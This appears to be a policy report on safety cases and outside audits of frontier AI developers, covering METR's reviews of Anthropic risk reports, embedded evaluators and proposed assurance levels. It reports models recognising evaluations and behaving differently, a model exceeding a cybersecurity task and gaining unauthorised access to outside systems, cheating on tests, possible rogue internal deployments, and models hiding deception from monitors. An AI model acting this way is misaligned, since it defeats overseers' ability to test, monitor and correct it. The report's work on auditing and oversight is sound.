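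In March 2024, Joshua Clymer and three co-authors sorted the possible arguments into types. Most of the later work has focused on three of those types.

| Argument | Claim | Typical evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inability | The model cannot do the dangerous task | Tests of dangerous capabilities | Testers may fail to bring out what the model can do |
| Safeguards | Other measures would stop the harm even if the model or a user attempted it | Attacks on the safeguards by people hired to defeat them | Real attackers may find a method the testers missed |
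| Trustworthiness | The model would not misbehave even if it could | Tests of its behaviour and study of how it works inside | The model may act differently when it recognises a test |

Clymer and colleagues added a fourth type of argument, intended for the more distant future, that relies on the judgement of AI advisers that have proved credible. Inability is the simplest argument, but a developer can no longer use it once a model acquires the ability in question. The developer then has to rely on safeguards or on the model's good behaviour, both of which are harder to demonstrate.

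The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has helped to write examples of all three. In November 2024 its researchers and others published a template for arguing that a model lacks dangerous hacking abilities. A developer following the template describes how someone could use the model to do harm, chooses test tasks that stand in for each step, and argues from the model's poor results on those tasks that the risk is low.

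In January 2025 Tomek Korbak and colleagues, some of them from the institute, sketched a safeguards argument for an AI agent that works inside an AI company and might try to smuggle out data. A team of testers would build models that attempt this and see whether the safeguards caught them. The argument depends on the testers bringing out the model's full ability, and on the safeguards working as well in daily use as in the test. That year, institute researchers also sketched a trustworthiness argument for an agent that learns to be honest through debates between AI systems.

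Developers have published similar work. In November 2024 Anthropic outlined three ways to argue that a more capable future model would not sabotage its work. In 2025 Google DeepMind researchers tested whether the models of the time could evade oversight and understand their own situation well enough to scheme against their developers. They found no worrying levels of either ability, but this finding applies only to the models they tested, and models have advanced a great deal since. Some developers now publish risk reports on particular models, and outsiders have begun to review these reports.

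The templates and sketches mostly concern hypothetical systems. They are useful because writing one requires stating each step, which lets a critic dispute a particular step. But they are not evidence that any company could make every step true.

### One claim and what it rests on

In an inability argument, a great deal depends on the claim that staff ran the dangerous-capability tests properly. A developer might support this with a description of the tests and a table of scores. But the claim also rests on facts about people and deadlines that such a table leaves out:

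- The testers had enough time before the release date to try different prompts and tools, and to train the model further on the dangerous task.
- They tested the version that the company went on to release.
- They knew the subject, for example virology or hacking, and had enough computing power.
- Someone decided what would count as a dangerous result before seeing the scores.
- The testers could investigate an ambiguous result even if this delayed the release.
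- Nobody had reason to fear reporting an unwelcome result.
- Staff who knew of a flaw in the tests told the people who wrote the safety case.

These facts matter especially because careless testing favours the developer. A tester who barely tries will find no dangerous ability, just as an auditor in Gujarat who measured nothing could report a clean factory. Suppose that someone thinks it equally likely that a model has a dangerous ability or lacks it. Testers with four weeks would find the ability 90% of the time if it existed, while testers with three days would find it 40% of the time. Neither group ever reports an ability that isn't there. If the tests find nothing:

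chance that the model lacks the ability = 1 / (1 + share of real abilities that the testers miss)

This is 1 / 1.1, or about 91%, with four weeks and 1 / 1.6, or about 63%, with three days. The numbers are invented, but the two teams could hand in identical tables of scores.

A single deadline can also undermine several parts of a safety case. If a launch date cuts the capability tests short, it has probably also cut short the attempts to break the safeguards. A reader who sees two arguments for safety may assume that one will hold if the other fails, even though both depend on tests rushed to meet the same deadline.

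### An organisational safety and security case

One proposal is an organisational safety and security case, which would make claims about the company as well as the model. It would need separate evidence that testers have the time and authority they need, that managers act on bad results, and that the company can protect its models from theft.

Safety cases in other industries already cover some of how an organisation manages safety. Offshore operators had to describe their safety management as well as their equipment. ONR's *Safety cases*, the guidance for British nuclear inspectors, lists safety culture, management and staffing levels among the matters a safety case should consider. *Frontier AI Auditing* argues for a similar approach to AI developers, on the grounds that risk comes from the combination of software, hardware and the way a company makes decisions. A model can also cause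 harm inside the company before release, which a case covering only released products would miss.

*Frontier AI Auditing* also recommends that auditors state the assumptions behind each conclusion and withdraw the conclusion when an assumption fails. For example, a conclusion about capability tests might hold only while the testing team keeps its present size and has at least three weeks with each final model. If half the team resigned, outsiders would know without waiting for the next audit that the conclusion no longer held.

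The main objection is that it is easier to make a weak claim look well supported when it concerns an organisation than when it concerns a pipe. A company could write that it has a strong safety culture and attach its whistleblowing policy and a favourable staff survey, which is weak evidence even at a nuclear plant. The document would also get longer, and Haddon-Cave found military safety cases already so long that they hid the main hazards. Language models make long documents easier to produce. ONR now expects disclosure of where AI was used to write or analyse a nuclear safety case.

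The Nimrod is also a discouraging precedent because the Ministry of Defence was trying to cut the costs of supporting its equipment by 20% in five years while the project team worked on the safety case. A chapter of the review reproduced by UKMAMS OBA, an RAF veterans' association, concludes that safety was no longer the top priority. An honest organisational case would have had to include this, but the officials writing it would have been the same ones who were under pressure to save money, and their superiors would have had to act on it. A 1998 report had already warned of the conflict between shrinking resources and growing demands on the Nimrod fleet, and they did not pay it enough attention.

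A narrower claim might have worked better. If the Nimrod safety case had stated that crews and maintainers at Kinloss had checked its description of the aircraft, QinetiQ could have disproved this with one telephone call. An AI developer could similarly state how often testers asked for more time in the past year, how often they got it, and what happened when they did not. A reviewer could spot-check these claims with the testers.

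This would not reveal everything that people at the company take for granted, and a developer could still choose which claims to include. A regulator could limit that choice by requiring certain claims, but companies might then learn merely to satisfy the list. Giving the reviewer access to documents would not be enough, since QinetiQ had access to the reports and did not open them. The reviewer would also need to speak to staff without their managers present and to work for a client other than the developer.

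## What outside reviewers have found at AI developers so far

QinetiQ missed the problems in the Nimrod's safety case because it did not read the reports it had. People who assess AI developers are more often limited by how little the companies let them see. Their access has ranged from reading published documents to working in a company's offices.

### Grades from public documents

The widest comparison based mainly on published material is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, collected evidence on nine companies until 3 June. It read research papers and model documentation, and sent the companies a questionnaire about matters they rarely disclose, such as whistleblower protection. Seven experts then graded each company in six domains covering 37 indicators. The experts chose their own weights, and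 the final scores are averages.

| Company | Overall grade | Score (maximum 4.3) | Governance and accountability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C− |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ |
| Z.ai | D− | 0.88 | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.87 | D− |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F |

The Future of Life Institute keeps each expert's grades confidential, so readers cannot tell how much the seven experts disagreed. Several of them are prominent critics of the industry, which may have lowered the grades overall but should have less effect on how the companies rank.

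On governance, the experts considered the text of Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable but criticised the company for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways. They found no clear channel for whistleblowers at the Chinese developer Z.ai. They wanted OpenAI to end its leaders' power to override the company's safety advisory group. They could not tell which body at Google DeepMind could stop a release without the executives' agreement.

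Comparing conduct with policy is better than grading the policy alone, but the experts could only count conduct that the companies had disclosed or someone had made public. A company that silences its staff without outsiders noticing would score better on this measure than Meta did. Public documents are more useful for catching broken promises. According to the index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause if their models came close to certain dangers.

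Anthropic received its B for governance shortly before disclosing a safety lapse. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company revealed in August that it had run 133 million exchanges with contractors while its bioweapon filters were off. The lapse lasted eleven months, most of them before the index stopped collecting evidence, but nobody could have discovered it from public documents. The disclosure also counts in Anthropic's favour, since hiding the lapse would have made its record look better.

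### Tests of models

Outside bodies also test the models themselves. In one test, the UK AI Security Institute asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated computer network. The institute had deliberately left the model connected to the internet, and the safeguards against hacking were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of the 43 runs the model went beyond the task and affected real people and organisations.

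That is a serious finding about the model, and Anthropic investigated it and published the results. But the test could not show whether anyone at the company had worried about such behaviour beforehand, or what would have happened to a person who said so. It also exposed a weakness in the institute's own standard practice of leaving the internet connection on, which the institute has since stopped doing.

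Companies also cite outside tests to support their own conclusions. Before releasing Mythos 5, Anthropic judged the model well below its human engineers at AI research and noted that testing by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, was consistent with this. Such agreement supports the measurement, but it is weaker evidence of how careful the company is, because a careless developer could also have a model that does poorly at a task.

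Tests of behaviour are also becoming harder to interpret. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. If models behave better when they suspect a test, their results will overstate how well they behave at other times, much like a hospital's performance during an inspection.

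### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

A reviewer can learn more about a company by checking the company's own account of the risks. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), published in October 2025, concluded that the risk of sabotage from the company's models was very low but not negligible. Sabotage here means harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic released the report together with an internal review and one by METR.

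METR has since reviewed several more of the company's reports. The table compares the terms of four reviews.

| Review | What METR could see | Anthropic's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025, sabotage | Unredacted report, internal review, sample test data, written answers, one staff interview | Review before publication, meant to protect confidential information |
| March 2026, sabotage | Unredacted report, internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions | Could redact or block the review |
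| October 2026, misalignment | Internal report only | Could redact or block the review |
| November 2026, automated research | Private report and extensive internal data | Could redact anything not already public |

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes how the first review worked. METR gave Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, including that training had not penalised the model for writing about deception in its reasoning. A model penalised for this may learn to stop mentioning deception but continue to deceive, and people who monitor its reasoning would then miss the deception.

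Anthropic first answered that the pressure on the model's reasoning had been negligible. When METR asked for details, the company investigated and found that its answer might be wrong, so it revised parts of its report. The mistake may well have been honest, since a developer can misunderstand its own practice until someone asks a specific question. An outsider is more likely to ask about something that everyone inside takes for granted.

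METR also wanted to check the answers with employees who had not seen them. Anthropic called for volunteers on its internal messaging system and let METR contact other staff privately. By the time it published the review, METR had interviewed only one person, whose account was broadly consistent with the company's. METR had also asked Anthropic to let all staff read the completed checklist. This safeguard takes little effort and makes a false answer riskier, because hundreds of people could recognise it.

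METR asked whether anyone had blown the whistle over the report or the work behind it. Anthropic replied that it had received no reports of breaches of its safety policy related to sabotage. An outsider cannot tell from this reply whether staff had no concerns or had some and did not report them. Inspectors of American nuclear plants face the same difficulty.

The reviews changed Anthropic's reports. An early draft of METR's 2025 review listed 23 issues, six of them significant. The final version listed 12, three of them significant, partly because Anthropic had rewritten sections in response. This is evidence that outside review improves the written argument, but weaker evidence that it improves the company's daily work. However, Anthropic also proposed reducing the training pressure on future models' reasoning.

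### The staff survey and the missing incident

By early 2026 Anthropic had a more capable model, Claude Opus 4.6, and less convincing evidence about its limits. The company relied largely on a survey in which none of 16 employees thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) pointed out that three of the employees had first answered that this was likely and two that it was already possible. All five changed their answers after someone followed up with them.

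The five employees may have misunderstood the question. METR thought the follow-up might also have pressured them, but it could not tell without a fuller description. This is probably the most interesting detail in the reviews for anyone assessing safety culture, because it concerns what happens to people who give an inconvenient answer. METR found the original answers in a document that Anthropic had published, so noticing them took careful reading but no special access. Finding out why the answers changed would have required private conversations with the employees.

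METR also disputed how much Anthropic's behavioural tests could rule out, because Opus 4.6 might recognise artificial scenarios and outsiders had seen it misbehave in minor ways that the company's assessment had not caught. METR counted 19 test runs in which the model cheated, compared with five for its predecessor, though it had not checked the two models in the same way. METR was uncertain about Anthropic's claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from the assessment.

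METR still agreed that the risk was very low. It was more confident because the public had been using the model for weeks without a major incident. The Nimrod's engineers reasoned similarly from 30 years of flying, but such a record includes only the incidents that someone noticed. In January 2026, an early version of Opus 4.6 had gained unauthorised access to an outside organisation's computer systems during a cybersecurity test, which Anthropic did not discover until August.

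Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how staff found a fourth cybersecurity incident while gathering material for METR. The company had already found three by searching about 141,000 test records, but that search had missed some records, including those that contained the fourth. The company then widened its search to 481 million records and found no other case as serious.

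The January incident happened in a test, not in public use, so METR's March statement was accurate. But METR had recommended in 2025 that Anthropic put more effort into finding and documenting incidents, because without that effort a report of no incidents means little. In this episode, the assessment also helped before the assessor had examined anything.

METR (2026) published its reviews of both the original report on Opus 4.6 and the version Anthropic revised in response, and recommended that people read the first review. Publishing both is useful because if a company can correct its report before anyone sees the criticism, readers learn how good the final report is but not how well the company judged the risk by itself.

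In May 2026 METR (2026) reviewed another Anthropic report, which argued that Opus 4.6 and earlier models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automating research. METR found that the report's evidence did not support this conclusion. The report again relied on a staff survey, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report alone, but accepted it because other evidence, including METR's own tests, had since indicated that the model could not do such work.

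METR therefore agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion even when it thought the argument for it was inadequate. METR may have been right each time, but nobody has yet seen it review a report whose main conclusion was known to be wrong, so how often it would catch one is unknown. Anthropic also chose its reviewer, and in Gujarat, letting companies choose their auditors was associated with lenient auditing. METR's criticisms do not suggest leniency, but a developer that disliked them could choose a different reviewer next time.

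### Six reviewers inside the company

Anthropic announced in October that a team from METR would get access similar to an employee's (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). The company wants evaluators to understand its systems nearly as well as it does, and says they should hold no shares in a company they evaluate. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people received company equipment and workspace.

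*Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), an article in Ukrainian, gives more of the terms. Anthropic encourages staff to talk to the team as they would to colleagues who work on the same risks. It gave up the right to block METR's findings but can require redactions in narrow categories, such as customer data and the design of its models. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified.

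These terms address several weaknesses of the earlier reviews. Reviewers who work in the building can hear about problems they would not have known to ask about, and can return to the same people when an answer seems odd. But the arrangement also gives METR's staff the badge and desk that Maurice Chiodo warned would make auditors reluctant to criticise. Rotating the team, as the NRC does with its resident inspectors, would limit this danger.

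A review from October shows how much the terms set for outside reviewers matter. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked under an earlier agreement and relied entirely on the internal version of the August report. They call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have blocked it but did not, and made no redactions.

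By contrast, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) drew on extensive internal data. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. This disagreement matters more than any in the earlier reviews, because crossing a threshold is supposed to affect what a developer does next.

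METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. This is a legitimate concern, and METR was free to give its overall conclusions and to list much of what was missing. But METR also reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and evidence of that kind benefits most from other people examining it.

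*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a difference between Anthropic's public and private statements that METR's access revealed. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. Anthropic's public statement was defensible, but it left out doubts that its staff had written down.

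Nearly all of this evidence comes from one company, which is probably among the most willing to be examined. METR also ran a pilot in February and March 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on AI agents that might operate beyond their developers' control, according to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Companies that refuse such reviews may have worse practices, and reviewers know least about them.

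### What employees have said

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter that asked the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The number of signatures is good evidence that worry about automated AI development is common, but it doesn't show whether any particular company tests its models properly.

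In September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic to warn about the danger of advanced AI. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes Coxon as writing that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but express fear in private. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon. Fortune (2026) quotes another researcher, Marks, as saying "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

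According to eWeek's *Anthropic Researcher Quits*, Coxon feared that competition could eventually push even a careful company into accepting greater risks. Coxon did not accuse Anthropic of cutting corners at the time, so an assessor could have found its current practice sound without contradicting this warning.

The most detailed account, Mills (2026), *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, came two months later and drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. The sources said that many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be safely released, and that these models were difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. Some wanted to stop training new models. Researchers and other employees feared that executives would put profits before safety, and several thought executives had lost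 touch with how serious the risks were.

An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company. Anthropic had already delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security.

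Two dozen sources show that the doubts exist, but not how common they are. Worried employees have more reason to talk to a journalist than contented ones, and Mills does not say how many of the sources worked at each company. Anonymity protects the sources but makes their accounts hard for others to check.

### What a reviewer could have found

Some of what insiders described was already public. In August, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic was heavily using a model internally that it had no plans to release. Reviewers could have established most of the rest, but by different methods.

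| Claim or event | How a reviewer could check it |
|---|---|
| The company uses stronger models than it sells | Ask for a list of internal models and their usage logs |
| Internal models are hard to contain | Read the incident records and repeat some of the tests |
| Bioweapon filters were off for months | Compare the stated safeguards with the system's settings |
| Staff doubt that the models can be released safely | Interview a random sample in private |
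| Executives are out of touch with the risks | Compare what staff reported with what executives received |
| Executives will choose profits over safety | Examine past decisions that cost the company money |

Interviews are the obvious way to learn about staff doubts, but they need to be numerous and confidential. If a reviewer picks employees at random from a large company:

chance of hearing a concern = 1 − (1 − s × c)ⁿ

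Here s is the share of staff who have the concern, c is the chance that such a person would mention it, and n is the number of interviews. Suppose that 20% of staff have serious doubts and half of those would admit it. One interview would have a 10% chance of uncovering the doubts, and 20 interviews would have an 88% chance. If only one in ten of the doubters would admit it, 20 interviews would have a 33% chance. Volunteers are not a random sample, so the chance could be much higher or lower if interviewees came from an open call.

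Reviewers also depend on companies to disclose their worst problems. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi (2026) welcomed Anthropic's many voluntary disclosures, provided the company was not silently omitting the most serious problems. A reviewer who can search the internal records can test for omissions to some extent, and employees who can contact the reviewer without going through the company could point out where to look.

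No reviewer can verify a prediction about what executives will do under pressure. The companies' replies to Mills are easier to check, because they concern things that have already happened or should leave a record. A reviewer could ask Anthropic who requested the delay in training, how long it lasted and whether managers resisted it. The reviewer could also look for a release at OpenAI that the new requirements held back.

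## Assurance levels for audits of AI developers

Outside reviewers have worked at AI developers on such different terms that their conclusions are hard to compare. Two reviewers may both conclude that the risk is low, one after reading a single document and the other after studying months of internal data. In January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* proposed that auditors state an assurance level for every audit, meaning a degree of confidence in their conclusions that depends on their time and access. Financial auditors already distinguish between "limited" and "reasonable" assurance.

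### The four levels

| Level | Duration | Access to systems | Access to the organisation | What auditors may still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (limited) | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, with safety filters on or off | Written statements, organisation chart, interviews with key staff | Gaps between documents and practice, undisclosed models |
| 2 (moderate) | Months at least | Partial view of how models work inside, samples of training and test logs | Decision records, past incidents, interviews across departments | Problems outside the sample, long-running concealment |
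| 3 (high) | Several years | Full access to all models, detailed logs, continuous monitoring | Any person, process or decision, including internal messages about safety | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
| 4 (very high) | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, checks on the computing hardware | Several audit teams, short-notice inspections, rewards for whistleblowers | Methods of evasion that no expert has thought of |

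At level 1, auditors run their own tests for dangerous capabilities and accept most of the company's statements without checking them. They might report that in three weeks they found no evidence that a model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At level 2, they repeat a sample of the company's own tests and check that the model they examined is the one customers use. This should expose careless work and selective reporting of good results.

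Level 3 auditors follow major decisions as they happen. They also account for the company's computing power, because a hidden training run would have to use some of it. Level 4 borrows from the verification of arms control treaties and is meant to work even if the company is determined to cheat. It could be used, for example, to check an agreement on AI safety between the United States and China.

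Audits at the lower two levels can catch mistakes but are unlikely to catch deliberate deception, because auditors assume that what they see is representative. Suppose a company runs 40 models internally and one of them lacks a safeguard. Auditors who examine four at random have a 10% chance of including that model, but no chance if the company leaves it off the list they sample from.

*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends level 1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. Its rough cost estimates are $300,000 to $600,000 for a level 1 audit, $1 million or more for level 2, and several million dollars a year for the upper levels. It projected that level 2 would become feasible by mid-2026, but levels 3 and 4 not before 2027, and then only with heavy investment. So for now, an audit can give meaningful assurance only about a company that is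 broadly honest.

### Abstraction errors

An audit can reach correct conclusions about the system it examined that don't hold for the company as a whole. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls this an abstraction error. For example, auditors may examine a company's best-known product and overlook a riskier internal model, or approve a safeguard that someone later switches off.

In one lapse, Anthropic's bioweapon filters did not run on the platforms where outside contractors talk to models and rate their answers. According to The Next Web, about 50,000 people had access to these platforms, and a setting intended for internal use had turned off both the filters and the logging of suspicious messages. Auditors who tested only the public product could have found its filters working and concluded that the company had this risk under control.

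Anthropic itself made the same error. Its February risk report did not cover the contractor platforms, and the company later raised its assessment of the risk at that time from very low to low. When it searched the old conversations, it found no clearly concerning misuse. Its staff overlooked the platforms for eleven months despite having full access to the systems, so access helps only if someone thinks to ask about the right system.

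The proposed remedy is to audit the company as a whole. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives a related reason: many risks depend as much on the procedures and norms around a model as on the model itself. For example, a risk may depend on whether the company's monitoring covers every place where the model runs.

### Where culture enters

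Safety culture becomes part of the audit mainly at level 2. Auditors read release checklists, records of decisions and escalation logs, which show who passed a problem up to senior staff and what happened to it. They then interview people from several departments to learn how staff make decisions in practice and compare this with the written policy.

For example, a policy may allow any tester to ask to delay a release. The escalation log shows three such requests in a year, each withdrawn by the tester within a day. The testers may have found mistakes in their own work, or managers may have talked them out of the requests. The auditors can use the log to decide whom to interview and what to ask.

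This evidence also affects how much auditors should trust the other evidence they collect. If interviews suggest that one team habitually cuts corners, its test results need closer checking. However, only level 3 explicitly includes an assessment of safety culture across departments, so a level 2 audit could examine several decisions closely without judging the culture behind them.

*Frontier AI Auditing* treats culture as slow to change and in need of a thorough assessment perhaps once or twice a year. That may be too seldom at a company that is growing fast or racing a competitor to a launch. Snorre Alpha had a blowout little more than a year after a favourable survey, and its new operator had reorganised it in between. It would make sense to reassess culture whenever a developer reorganises its safety team or several members of that team resign.

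### Reviews against a developer's own framework

A narrower review would assess only whether a developer follows its own safety framework. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) calls this a compliance review and distinguishes it from an adequacy review, which assesses whether the framework is good enough to control the risks. Anthropic and G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, had already committed to compliance reviews when the paper was written.

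They describe minimalist, more ambitious and comprehensive versions of an audit. In the minimalist version, a big accounting firm reads material such as public documents and organisation charts, the developer announces that a review took place, and no decision has to wait for the result. This would do little to show whether the developer complies in practice or only on paper. In the comprehensive version, accountants and AI specialists also interview staff and examine technical systems every year, and the developer delays certain actions until it complies in key areas.

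The comprehensive version turns each commitment into something a reviewer can check. If the framework requires tests before every release, the reviewer could look for a dated record of the tests and the name of the person who accepted the results. Some commitments are too vague to check this way. Homewood and colleagues quote Anthropic's statement that it "may also solicit external expert input" before final decisions, which the company satisfies whether or not it seeks any input.

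A company can also change its framework. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons used to cover AI that can "significantly help" dangerous people and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce expertise. Anthropic says its models may give such people significant help but do not meet the new threshold. The change may be justified, but a compliance review would establish only that the company had followed the version in force. The review would be more informative if the reviewer also listed every commitment the company had weakened since the last review.

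Employees may not tell reviewers everything they know. They may fear retaliation, doubt that speaking up would change anything, or worry about breaking a confidentiality agreement. Homewood and colleagues also cite research in which groups of employees acted dishonestly when they shared a reward. A successful release or a rising company valuation could be such a reward at an AI developer. Private interviews would help, and so would a clear statement from managers about what staff are free to tell reviewers.

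Despite these limits, a compliance review has the advantage that a company can clearly fail it. An assessor can more easily prove that a promised test never took place than that a company's culture is poor. A series of broken promises is also evidence about the culture. American nuclear inspectors reason similarly when they look for patterns in a plant's faults.

### Pilots in 2026

Miles Brundage, lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, co-founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that promotes such audits. In *The Launch of AVERI*, he mentioned plans for pilot audits but said the institute was not trying to become an auditor itself. AVERI does not appear to have published any pilot results yet.

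METR went further in its pilot in February and March, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each shared their most capable internal models and private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but could not make it very hard to shut down.

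METR acknowledged the pilot's weaknesses. Any company could have withdrawn without the public knowing, so readers cannot tell whether a fifth company took part and left. METR sometimes omitted unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, although a government or customer might find such comparisons especially useful.

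METR's later assessment at Anthropic comes closer to level 2. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that a small team spent 11 weeks on it, interviewed about 15 employees and examined data on staffing, computing power and the performance of unreleased models. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, though the figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. The team did not have unrestricted access, and it studied the pace of research rather than how the company treats risk.

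OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) praises the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms under which Transluce staff will spend six weeks examining OpenAI's internal tests for problems such as deception. OpenAI approves the individual assessors, decides on requests for further access and can ask for redactions. Transluce may not publish results about models that exist only inside the company. However, it will disclose which requests OpenAI refused, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report.

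Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer project in which six people will work inside OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine the measures that control them. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that by 4 December Apollo was saying OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. The limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definite finding.

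Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) had earlier suggested that the developer state its safety claims and the evaluators try to verify or disprove them. If the developer has to publish the claims first, readers can see which ones the evaluators could not test.

### The design compared with evidence from inspections

Norway's sepsis inspections provide good support for level 2's emphasis on records, because old patient records revealed delays that many managers lacked data on. An AI developer, though, may have far too many records for people to read. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes METR's investigation of a hack by a swarm of AI agents at OpenAI. The agents left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them extremely long. METR spent roughly $400,000 on AI models to analyse the evidence, as much as the estimated cost of an entire level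 1 audit, and could not be sure that the models had read it correctly. Decision records and escalation logs are short enough for people to read themselves, and they reveal more about how managers respond to bad news.

The levels only partly include re-checking. Level 2 auditors repeat some of the developer's tests, but nobody repeats the auditors' own measurements, as someone did in Gujarat. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that oversees American financial auditors, but in its description of the levels, an oversight body that can inspect the audit first appears at level 3. A lenient auditor at level 2 could therefore go unnoticed for years.

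The requirement that someone other than the company pay the auditors also starts only at level 3. At level 2, auditors must disclose their terms and avoid depending on one client, which is weaker protection than the Gujarat trial suggests they need. *Frontier AI Auditing* acknowledges the problem and calls for progress by the end of 2026 on other ways to pay auditors.

Some assessors avoid financial dependence on developers by working for free. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, and Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI for its pilot. But these assessors still need the company to grant them access again. METR says that its work relies on strong working relationships with developers, and that this influenced how strongly it objected to redactions. An auditor may be as reluctant to lose access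 as to lose a fee. A regulator that assigned auditors and guaranteed their access would address both problems.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says that few organisations can do rigorous and secure assessments of frontier models, and that results are hard to compare without technical standards. Accounting firms know how to check compliance but know little about frontier AI, while groups such as METR understand frontier AI but know little about checking compliance. Homewood and colleagues therefore suggest combining the two.

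There is less evidence on length of stay, since no study of hospitals or workplaces compared short visits with long ones. At level 3, a lead auditor would spend several years at a company, but Davis-Besse's resident inspectors failed to understand the warning signs there despite also having years to do so. Such a long stay would also make it more important to rotate individual auditors.

Surprise inspections appear only at level 4. Their absence from the other levels probably matters little, since the Danish trial found little difference between announced and unannounced surveys, and assessors can use old logs to see how people worked before they expected a visit.

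An assurance level also describes only how much the auditors know, and someone still has to act on their findings. The Norwegian inspectors returned twice to check on improvements, and in Gujarat the plants most at risk of closure accounted for most of the drop in pollution. A modest audit that can delay a release might therefore change more at a developer than a thorough one that managers can ignore.

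### Why results will be hard to measure

Researchers could evaluate hospital inspections partly because hospitals are unusually easy to compare. AI developers differ from them in several ways.

| | Hospitals | Frontier AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| How many there are | Thousands in the United States alone | 12 companies had published a safety framework by May 2025 |
| Outcomes | Deaths and readmissions, counted routinely | Few serious incidents and no agreed way to count them |
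| Good practice | Often well defined, such as antibiotics within an hour | No generally accepted criteria with enough detail |
| Pace of change | Mostly gradual | Systems can change within days |
| Who may be harmed | Mainly patients in the hospital | People anywhere, including those who never use the product |
| Records | Staff write many of them by hand | Computers create most of them automatically |

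The last difference favours AI developers as objects of assessment, but the small number of incidents is a severe problem. As an invented example, six developers have three serious incidents a year between them, and the rate halves after audits begin. Researchers want an 80% chance of detecting this change with a test at the 5% significance level. If incidents occur independently, the time they need before and after the change is roughly:

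years on each side = (1.96 + 0.84)² / (2 × (√3 − √1.5)²) ≈ 15

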